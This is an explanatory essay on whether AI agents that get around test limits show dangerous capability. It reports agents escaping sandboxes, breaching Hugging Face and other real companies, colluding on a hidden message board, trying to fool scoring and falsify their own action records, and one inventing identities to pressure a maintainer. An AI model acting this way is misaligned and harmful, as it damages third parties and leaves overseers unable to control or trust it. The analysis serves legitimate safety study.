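# When AI agents get around the limits of their tests: is it evidence of dangerous capability?

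## What counts as getting around a test, and what it could show

AI agents are language models with tools that let them run code, open files and sometimes browse the internet over many steps with little supervision. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers test what these agents can do, including skills that would be dangerous if misused, such as breaking into computers. Occasionally an agent reaches the goal of a test by a route that the rules forbid or that the testers thought they had blocked. Some researchers take these incidents as early evidence that agents can escape confinement and defeat security measures, while others attribute them to badly built tests or to the agents' tendency to take shortcuts.

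OpenAI (2024) described an early and well-documented case from September 2024 in the system card for o1-preview, one of its first models trained to reason at length before answering. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its testing, risks and safeguards. The test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the player has to break into a deliberately weak computer system and recover a hidden string of text, the flag. On this attempt, a bug in OpenAI's test infrastructure kept the target system from starting, so the exercise could not be solved in the intended way. While looking for the missing target, the model found that a configuration error had left open a management service for the machine that hosted the exercises. The model briefly tried to find out why the exercise was broken, failed to fix it, and then used the service to get the flag.

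In a single sentence, OpenAI called the behaviour "benign" and within the range of system administration and troubleshooting that it expects models to perform, and also wrote that the example "reflects key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as money, computing power and access, because those help with almost any goal. OpenAI invoked it because the model, finding its goal impossible, had gathered more resources and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way. The two descriptions are compatible. A human technician might well have done the same thing when faced with a server that was down, and the same pattern would be worrying in an agent with a worse goal or access to a more valuable machine. OpenAI added that its infrastructure had stayed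 secure and did not depend on the boundary in question for its security.

In the same card, OpenAI rated o1-preview's cybersecurity risk Low on a scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical. With twelve attempts at each challenge, the final version of the model solved 43.0% of the high-school challenges, none of the college-level ones and 7.3% of the professional ones. The version in the incident lacked the released model's extra safety training, but OpenAI judged the two about equal in skill. So a model that did poorly on the hacking challenges still got a flag through the test infrastructure.

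OpenAI published the *o1 system card* (2024), for the full version of the model, three months later. It again rated cybersecurity risk Low, and said it had not observed the behaviour it had seen with o1-preview on these tasks. On a revised version of the exercises, o1 scored lower than o1-preview: 13% against 25% at college level, and 13% against 16% at professional level. The absence of the behaviour is hard to interpret. The flaw that o1-preview used may have been fixed, the model's tendencies may have changed, or, by chance, no exercise may have broken in the same way.

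Far more serious cases followed in 2026, most notably in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models under test got past the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The older case is still worth knowing because it is small enough to examine in detail.

### The terms

An agent circumvents a test when it reaches the test's goal by an action that the rules forbid or that the designers meant to make impossible. The o1-preview incident meets at least the second condition, since OpenAI did not mean the service to be reachable. A solution is not a circumvention merely because it is unexpected. In a footnote to the o1-preview card, OpenAI noted that most of the solutions its models had found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen, such as a simple technique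 where the published guides show only an advanced one. OpenAI counted those challenges as solved, which is reasonable because the models had still broken into the target.

It is not always clear what counts as getting around a test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) concedes that finding hidden efficiencies and shortcuts can be just what one wants from an intelligent agent, which makes the boundary hard to draw during training. Security exercises are especially awkward because they instruct the agent to attack something but rely on it to respect limits on what it attacks.

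The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, uses the term "cheating". Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or explicitly disallowed, taken to reach a goal through a shortcut or workaround that the task should not permit. The label does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. It also covers failed attempts, whereas a circumvention is by definition successful.

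Reward hacking is an older term from reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a model receives a numerical reward for good results and learns to do whatever raises it. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score, in training or in a test, without doing the task as intended. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, distinguishes this from specification gaming, a broader notion in which an agent satisfies the letter of any objective while missing its point. Reward hacking targets the measuring mechanism itself. In 2024, OpenAI used the term more loosely, for any case where a model found an easier way to its goal in a task that was underspecified or that a bug should have made impossible. When an old system card uses the term this way, it is partly describing a flaw in the task.

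Most agent tests run inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems to keep the agent's actions from affecting them. A misconfiguration is an error in how the testers set up the sandbox, such as leaving open an internet connection they should have closed.

Much of the disagreement depends on the distinction between capability and propensity. A model's capability is what it can do when it tries, with specified tools, time and computing budget. Its propensity is how often it does something unprompted when it has the chance. Models with similar capability can differ in propensity. Thaman gave thirteen models office-like tasks (cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs) that had an honest solution but where shortcuts were also available. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9%, so they were about equally capable on this measure.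 Opus 4.5 took an illegitimate shortcut in none of its standard runs, while o3 did so in 11.8%.

Thaman also contrasts this design with an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, whose tasks have no honest solution, so every pass must be a fabrication. He says ImpossibleBench measures the capability to fabricate, while his own benchmark measures the propensity to exploit. OpenAI's broken exercise was accidentally an impossible task of this kind. It showed what o1-preview could do without an honest solution, but very little about how often the model would have resorted to an exploit if an honest solution had been available.

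Capability is hard to measure because a model's results depend on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities, which is called elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the European Union's code of practice for AI developers as requiring elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art. Examples include more computing time per answer, better tools, further training and better prompts. Elicitation can make a large difference. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for catastrophic risks, tested o1-preview in 2024 with a simple scaffold (the software around a model that feeds it information and carries out its commands) and found it weaker than the best public models. With a slightly adapted scaffold, it matched the best of them.

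For this reason, testers treat their results as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI wrote in the December 2024 card that its evaluations were a lower bound on potential risk, since more prompting, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out behaviour nobody had yet seen. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, states that in any assessment, the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Circumventions matter partly because they can raise that lower bound without any elicitation, by demonstrating an ability the test was not built to measure.

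### Four grades of skill

Some ways of getting around a test take far more skill than others, and a headline that a model "broke out of its test" could describe almost any of them.

The least demanding way to get around a test is hard-coding, which means writing the expected answer straight into a program that should have computed it. Inventing results is closely related. In one of Thaman's runs, the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was asked to train and evaluate a small statistical model. It handed in made-up performance figures and passed the automatic checks, and only a recomputation on hidden data exposed them. A student could do the same by understanding what the marker wants, without breaking into anything.

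The next grade is looking up a solution, online or in files that happen to contain it. The agent has to search well and recognise what it finds, and developers train both skills into it for ordinary work. Hamin and Edelman point out in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that an agent test has to give the model tools, which it can use to cheat. Their centre used an AI-based tool to search its own past transcripts for such cases. This grade seems to be by far the most common. OpenAI found that the vast majority of cheating in its training runs involved finding answers on public websites or in version history, the stored record of a program's earlier drafts.

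The third grade is using access that someone left open. The agent doesn't have to break through any barrier, but it must notice the opening and know how to use it, and some cases take much more knowledge than others. In one of Thaman's runs, o3 copied answers that the grading system kept within the agent's reach, and took two actions to do what takes about eight when done honestly. The o1-preview case ranks higher within this grade because the model had to recognise an unfamiliar service, work out what it controlled and use it in a way that its instructions had not mentioned. That takes real technical competence, of a kind that any system administrator has.

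The highest grade is defeating a working security barrier, meaning one that its builders set up correctly and that would have stopped a less able intruder. The agent has to find a flaw that others have missed, adapt a known flaw to the system, or obtain credentials that nobody gave it. The OpenAI models of July 2026 reached this grade, but o1-preview did not come close.

The grades are ordered only by skill. Hard-coding an answer despite an explicit ban may break the rules more clearly than using unprotected access in a hacking exercise, and a clumsy action on a live system can do more damage than a skilled one in an isolated test environment. One incident can also span several grades. An agent may start with unprotected access and then meet a real barrier, in which case the skill it showed is that of the hardest step it completed.

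### Opportunity, disposition and ability

An agent gets around a test only when three conditions hold at once. There must be an opportunity, meaning that a way around the test actually exists. The agent must also have a disposition to take it and the ability to succeed.

Several research groups have made similar divisions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of AI agents at work inside four large developers, sorts its facts into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed, given the safeguards). Under the EU's code of practice, as explained by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers should consider a model's propensities and affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) as well as its capabilities. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting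 and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) borrows its three-part scheme from criminology and divides misaligned motive into curiosity beyond authorised scope, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouritism towards AI, and sycophancy.

None of those five motives fits o1-preview especially well. The simplest account is that it kept working on its assigned task after the task had become impossible, though exploring its network and acquiring access could also be described as curiosity or power-seeking. "Disposition" is the safer word because it covers stubbornness as well as more sinister motives.

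A second broken test shows how much the outcome can depend on opportunity. UK AISI misconfigured one of its own security exercises, which likewise made it impossible to solve. The model under test was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, and UK AISI reported no damage or leak, but wrote that it could have succeeded against less securely built systems. Counting only successes would record an incident for o1-preview and none for this model, although this model went further out of bounds. The outcomes differed largely because of the state of the infrastructure each model encountered.

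Some experiments measure disposition and ability separately. *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (2025) measures the share of runs in which a model attempts to cheat and the share of those attempts that succeed. Multiplying the two gives the share of runs in which the model gets around the test. Suppose one model makes an attempt in half its runs and succeeds one time in ten, while another makes an attempt in a tenth of its runs and succeeds half the time. Both get around the test in 5% of runs, so counting incidents would not reveal that the second model is less reckless but more skilled and more dangerous.

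Opportunity can change the total just as much. Thaman closed openings in his test environment, for example by restricting access to files and tightening the checks. The models and their training stayed the same, but the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Most of the exploits had depended on those openings.

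The three factors are not independent at the top grade of skill. An obvious flaw is an opportunity for any agent, but a flaw that no human has noticed, in software everyone believes to be sound, is an opportunity only for an agent able to find it. As agents improve, environments that used to count as closed begin to count as open, even though nobody has changed them. It then becomes partly a matter of taste whether to attribute a workaround to the environment's weakness or to the agent's skill.

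A success therefore proves that all three factors were present on one occasion. Observers disagree about which of the three an incident should change their view of. Even reviews of the field classify reward hacking differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists it among the capabilities that might lead to a loss of control, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions it under growing evidence of deceptive capabilities. Thaman treats it as a propensity that varies sharply with a model's training style.

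### The threats at issue, and three ways to read an incident

Three threats underlie the argument over tests. In a sandbox escape, an agent gets out of the environment built to contain it and acts on systems it was not given access to. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case, in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In a security bypass, an agent defeats working protections, such as access controls on a company's servers. In autonomous replication, an AI system would obtain the computing power, money and copies of itself it needs to keep running without human help.

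These threats require very different abilities. An agent can leave a poorly closed sandbox without defeating any serious security, and an agent that defeats good security once may still be unable to pay for a server or stay hidden on one for a month. The o1-preview incident is only marginally relevant to the first threat, because the model went outside its exercise but remained contained by the surrounding infrastructure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds the evidence still insufficient to determine whether and how present capabilities and propensities would grow into a risk of losing control.

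There are three main views of what an incident adds to that evidence. The first is that an agent that has got around a barrier has proved it can, even if the testers made mistakes. The second is that most incidents mainly show errors in how people built the tests, and an agent that exploited such an error has shown little about what it would do when faced with a barrier that worked. The third is that cheating is evidence of disposition more than of ability. UK AISI researchers support this view with their finding that more capable models do not attempt to cheat more often.

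## The view that a successful circumvention proves the ability

Some people take a successful circumvention as proof of ability because a model must be able to do what it has already done. They add that planned tests sometimes miss abilities because testers do not always manage to draw them out. On this view, an agent that breaks through real defences without being asked to has shown a minimum level of ability, and a low score on some other test does not lower that minimum.

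A successful circumvention shows that a model has the ability only under the conditions in which it succeeded, and it reveals little about reliability. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking into some system on each run. A tester who runs it ten times has a 99% chance of seeing no break-ins, while a tester who runs the same agent a thousand times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

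The claim about planned tests rests on how much elicitation can change a result, as METR found with o1-preview. A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, but also because of a poor prompt, too little time, a refusal or bad luck. A success is much harder to attribute to anything other than ability. The main alternative explanation is that the barrier was missing or broken, as it was for o1-preview, so the argument is strongest when the barrier belonged to a live system that somebody was defending. OpenAI's models got past barriers of that kind in July 2026.

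### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to turn a known flaw in a piece of software into a working attack that retrieves a flag. According to its August report, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Each agent ran in its own sandbox without direct internet access and could install software packages only through a service inside OpenAI's network. The instructions limited it to the specified flaw.

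The agents in the attack ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The other was an unnamed research prototype of comparable size, which a small number of OpenAI staff used internally. OpenAI had trained the prototype to persist at long tasks and to collaborate with other agents, and never meant to release it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on the prototype and about 5% on Sol.

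The first signs had come weeks earlier, in May, when agents in training began leaving one another messages on shared infrastructure. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the internal package service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it did not need to be stopped. OpenAI discovered the full intrusion only after the agents' traffic knocked out the service on 4 July. It then rebuilt the service and blocked the flaw that the agents had used. When it resumed the tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that agents had been writing to each other.

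On 8 July agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service. That evening an agent started a new message board. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to have no contact with each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They pooled their findings and divided up the work, and one agent sent out hundreds of assignments.

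Most of these agents were stuck on impossible tasks, and within hours the group had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task in the benchmark. According to Wijk and colleagues, submitting those flags would have earned full marks. The agents held back because the benchmark's published paper had led them to expect a check on how they had obtained the flag, though OpenAI's version had no such check. They spent the following days looking for ways around it, and some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The same search led to the attack on Hugging Face, which hosted data that might have shown how the scoring worked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, judge that the agents were looking more for information about the scoring than for solutions.

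On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the public internet. Early the next morning the agents obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on the production systems that serve its customers. In less than 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access in several clusters of machines. By the end, OpenAI reports, they had run code on 41 of the production workers that process uploaded datasets, obtained company credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

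Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of its own AI-based monitoring and had shut the agents out by 13 July. Much of the activity had already died down because a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. The outside investigators never learned why. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, contains no finding of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know which model they ran on.

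Neither did OpenAI. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert went off about agents in OpenAI's research network. The next day, staff going through the agents' files found Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced because an intruder had taken them. That was twelve days after the agents first reached the internet and nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

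The alert of 19 July came from a different incident, in which agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. Some of these agents ran on another unreleased model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model. OpenAI treats this incident as separate from the Hugging Face breach, and its account of the incident is the only detailed one.

### What the outside investigators could see

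Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board. They found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

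The investigators nearly missed much of this. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said they picked messages at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and found that their transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents on the board. OpenAI then ran a broader search and supplied a set of transcripts that covered well over 90% of the board's activity. Nearly all the published findings come from that set. Until the team had it, Cotra said, they could not tell whether the agents' talk of holds and vetoes had any function or was "some sort of weird play-acting".

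Wijk and colleagues could examine only the period OpenAI chose, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI also agreed the list of questions with them and had the right to redact anything that was not public. They write that, apart from gaps they point out, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They could not run the prototype because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so they could not repeat any part of the attack to see how often it worked.

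The most awkward limit for judging capability is that AI agents did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), far too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators delegated the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors, and they warn that its summaries may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". Their findings about how skilfully the agents worked together should therefore carry somewhat less weight.

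The evidence for the break-in itself is stronger. Hugging Face reconstructed it from its own log of more than 17,000 events before it knew who the attacker was. It used AI to do this, but the model came from a different developer. The matching credentials then linked the two companies' records.

### What people concluded about capability

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". UK AISI had already shown that Sol and similar models could carry out long, multi-step attacks on simulated networks, and OpenAI concluded that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". It added that advanced models can find and use new ways into real systems even without access to the source code.

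OpenAI goes further in the August report, describing the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation and advising other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. OpenAI had mixed incentives in describing the incident. It was an embarrassing failure of containment, but publicising it also promoted the models as capable, and the July statement ends by inviting defenders to apply for access to them.

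Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which came out the next day, accepts that the models had the ability but argues that no one should have been surprised. The research group, which tracks AI progress, cited five sets of planned tests that had led it to expect this kind of attack from the best models with their safeguards off. Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over the whole of UK AISI's simulated corporate network, which would take human experts several days. Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking skills, had reported that Sol found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices.

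If Epoch AI is right, this incident gives little support to the claim that planned tests underestimate ability, because the tests had already suggested the ability was there. The lower bound doesn't depend on that claim. An unplanned success is informative even when it only confirms what the tests suggested, since simulated networks may lack things that real ones have, such as defenders who notice an intruder and respond. The July incident mostly added evidence that the ability carries over to real networks.

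The tests may have missed the agents' ability to work together. Epoch AI was writing on 22 July, before the public knew that hundreds of agents had done so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, considers this cooperation the whole reason for alarm. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) wrote that the attack "demonstrates a culture of emergent cooperation among AI systems", and that humans have historically been very bad at cooperating in this way.

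Cotra, who had seen the transcripts, was also impressed. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents' joint projects had been "surprisingly successful and ambitious". In some of them, agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could benefit only the others, and the group learned things about the scoring that a lone agent could not have found out.

Clark's comparison with humans seems exaggerated. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents overwrote each other's work and ignored agreed holds, and that one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. By 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scoring, which was the goal of their largest projects. Their cooperation wasn't wholly spontaneous either, since OpenAI had trained the prototype to collaborate, although only through an official channel. Still, about 1,200 agents showed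 an ability in its own right by working together for days in a setting where none of them should have known the others existed.

### Objections from the conditions of the attack

About 700 agents took part in the attack, and it may be that none of them could have managed it alone. A group that shares its discoveries can have an ability that none of its members comes close to having. Suppose that an attack takes five separate discoveries, and that each agent has a 1% chance of making any given one. A lone agent would have a one in ten billion chance of making all five. A group of a thousand agents that share everything would succeed more than 99.9% of the time, because at least one agent would almost certainly make each discovery. This example treats the discoveries as independent, which the real ones were not, and nobody knows the real odds.

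Wijk and colleagues believe that something like this happened, at least in the projects aimed at the scoring. They think that even very long-lived agents of similar skill probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones alone, though they say this is hard to know without further experiments. The obvious experiment would be to give one agent the whole group's computing budget, but OpenAI has locked the prototype away, so this can't be done for now.

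This objection attributes the ability to the group instead of a single agent, but the ability still exists. Nearly all members of the group were copies of a single model, and they found and organised each other without human help. Anyone who could run one copy could have run hundreds. It makes no difference to a company whether one very skilled agent breaks in or several hundred moderately skilled ones do.

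Individual agents also achieved a good deal. On 9 July, according to OpenAI, two agents running the prototype independently took full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox, and one of them then reached the internet. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the Hugging Face breach to a single instance of the prototype. Wijk and colleagues instead credit two different agents with the first access to internal data and the first commands run on Hugging Face's servers, with hundreds of others joining in between. In both accounts, single agents found new flaws in a real company's systems, though they could draw on the others' notes.

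The objection that the prototype was not released is weaker. Its release status matters for deciding who is at risk today, since no customer or criminal can use a model that OpenAI has shut down. But it does not affect what the model could do, and an unreleased model can still cause harm. This one was running on OpenAI's own computers when it broke into another company. It was also no larger than other models of its time, so if it was more dangerous than Sol, the difference presumably came from training, which another developer could repeat.

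The objection is more useful when it concerns what the incident shows about Sol, the model that people can buy. The actions OpenAI lists for the Sol agents are modest. One agent repeated an attack that another agent had already worked out, ran code on a Hugging Face production worker and obtained temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further. Others used credentials already available on the public internet or the message board to create a repository or copy a few rows of private data. None of this required Sol to find a new flaw, which it had already done in Irregular's planned tests. Those tests therefore established a higher minimum for Sol's ability than the incident did.

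Soon after the disclosure, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, argued in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that OpenAI had skewed the test toward a bad result by disabling the filters, and that the result was therefore "kind of an upper bound" on how bad things could be. This is close to the opposite of the lower-bound reading, but the two are about different quantities. Marcus is concerned with ordinary use, where the safeguards matter. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running its models with the software and instructions used in its coding product could reduce their tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than 99%.

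Those effects are large, but they concern what a model is inclined or permitted to do. A model that stops attacking when its instructions change still has the skill. Even for models without safeguards, the July attack was hardly an upper bound on ability. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, the rules of the task forbade it, and many agents stopped running partway through. OpenAI had turned off the filters on its own models, but Hugging Face's defences were all in place. Marcus himself granted that the incident put serious pressure on cybersecurity.

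The computing budget is harder to deal with. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never found the message board, and some ran for days. It allowed some of them to do far more reasoning than its public products permit, and the higher the limit, the more likely they were to join the board. Every capability depends on some amount of computing, so a large budget does not invalidate the result. But OpenAI has not published the amounts, so outsiders cannot work out what the attack cost, and it is difficult to say who else could have afforded it.

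There is also some doubt about how strong the defences were. The threat-intelligence firm Recorded Future also finds the incident worrying, but in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* it rejects OpenAI's explanation of why and blames poor governance. OpenAI's phrase "hardened production environments" seems generous, because the agents used credentials that people had left in public view, which takes little skill. Hugging Face says AI platforms are "uniquely exposed" where they process uploaded data, and a company that does not process strangers' files would not have this weakness. The attack also took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

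But the models used more than published passwords. Epoch AI counted at least three previously unknown flaws that they had used across the two companies' systems. Human intruders also routinely combine leaked credentials with new flaws, and nobody concludes from this that they lack skill. The agents defeated some real defences, but this alone doesn't show that they could have broken into a bank or a power company. That depends on how similar those targets are to Hugging Face.

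### The lower bound that remains

Once these conditions are attached, the incident supports a different minimum for each system involved.

| System | What it did in July 2026 | What it had to work with |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents, some 95% of them running the prototype | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to parts of them and copied private code and data, all without human direction | No filters, runs of up to several days, an undisclosed computing budget and credentials that users had leaked |
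| Single agents running the prototype | Took control of the machine hosting their sandbox; reached the internet; found new flaws in Hugging Face's systems | The same conditions, plus access to other agents' findings |
| A single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol | Repeated a known attack and ran code on one Hugging Face production worker, but could not get further | The same conditions, plus a method that another agent had already worked out |

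None of these entries is a success rate. A handful of agents made the discoveries that hundreds of others then used, and nobody has rerun the attack to see whether a second group would make them again. If a similar group failed against a similar company, that would be a good reason to lower the estimated success rate of such attacks, but it would not change any entry in the table.

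## The view that incidents mostly reveal faulty tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had to find an unknown flaw before they could reach the internet. In most of the other published incidents, the testers had left a connection open, by mistake or on purpose. People who blame the tests also point out that many of the tasks had no solution within the rules, which gave a persistent agent a reason to look outside them, and that testers had told some of the agents that everything around them was simulated. Where all of this is true, an incident is better evidence of how people built the test than of what the model can do.

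### Open connections

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records for models that had reached the internet from test environments that should have been closed. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. Four of the six runs involved the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes all four.

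Irregular, which also ran planned tests of Sol, had built all the exercises. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, but Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without their usual filters.

In Anthropic's July assessment, the incident with the most serious impact involved Claude Opus 4.7. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the fictional company it was supposed to attack, failed to get the flag, and then came across a real company with nearly the same name. It broke in, downloaded user records and deleted an account. Across the four runs against this company, Opus 4.7 obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

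An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched about 9,000 other targets for a replacement and broke into one company's application. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but another configuration error kept the abort command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it took control of a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

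Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to the public registry from which most Python programs are installed. The package was intended for the fictional company, but 15 outside systems installed it instead, all probably run by security firms that inspect new packages. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into its operator's live database. The registry removed the package in less than an hour.

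According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, none of the four models had to "hack out" of anything to do this. Anthropic wrote that in the three incidents it knew about in July, the models had used basic techniques and had not exploited any complex vulnerability. The incidents also barely qualify as rule-breaking, because the prompts described internet access as absent but did not forbid it, and did not list which systems were in scope. Anthropic now advises testers to write such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

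Anthropic also searched its recent internal tests of unreleased models for real breakouts. In the tests that used its own sandbox software, it found no model that had broken through the sandbox to reach outside resources, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used. OpenAI had a similar case, separate from the Hugging Face attack. According to Digital Trends' *ai models from anthropic and openai were caught breaking the rules again*, one of its models hacked a real website after an outside laboratory mistakenly left the model connected to the internet.

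Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this figure doesn't measure how often Claude models misuse an open connection, because an agent in a properly closed environment has no connection to misuse. A better estimate comes from a hacking exercise that UK AISI ran in July 2026, with the developers' filters disabled and the internet deliberately switched on so that agents could download tools.

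On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system and stopped the tests within about an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused real harm.

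UK AISI emphasises that no agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. Anthropic likewise found "no evidence here of an escape from a secure environment", according to a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet for anything but its intended purpose, or to leave real people alone. The institute had thought safety-trained models would not need such instructions.

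### Tasks with no solution

An open connection makes it possible for an agent to get out, but agents often looked for a way out because they could not finish their task. In two of Anthropic's four incidents the target had disappeared, and in a third the model had worked on its target for a long time without success.

OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face incident found that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%) were never solved by any agent, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Some of this gap is expected, because an agent that has solved its task has little reason to ask for help. Some of the unsolved tasks may also have been very hard rather than impossible. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the agents' joint effort depended on agents that had nothing useful left to do.

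One of Anthropic's experiments supports this explanation more directly. Researchers restarted the internal research model from different points in its transcript, a method called resampling, and changed its instructions to let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When they restarted it from the moment its target went down, the model quit within four turns every time. When they restarted it later, when it was already considering whether the internet it had reached was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of cases. A working way to give up would probably have prevented this incident if the model had had it early enough.

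Both of UK AISI's cases involved faulty tasks too. In the first, described earlier, a model tried to reach the institute's own infrastructure during an exercise that a misconfiguration had made unsolvable. In the July incident, the prompts in a number of runs misled the agent into believing it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the exercise. UK AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more "transgressive" solutions, but does not consider this a full explanation. In some runs, agents behaved the same way even though they had all the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly.

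Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every task can be solved before they run it. It has found the same fault in training, where the damage may last longer. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and in that time flagged more than 10% of them for problems including broken tasks and opportunities for reward hacking. To see how such environments can affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 of them. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack outside companies.

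Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight released models in the comparison carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through this sort of training did so in 38% of runs. This result adds to the case against faulty environments, but it also weakens the conclusion that incidents mostly reveal faulty tests, because a model that has learned bad habits from broken training tasks brings them to tests that work.

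### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

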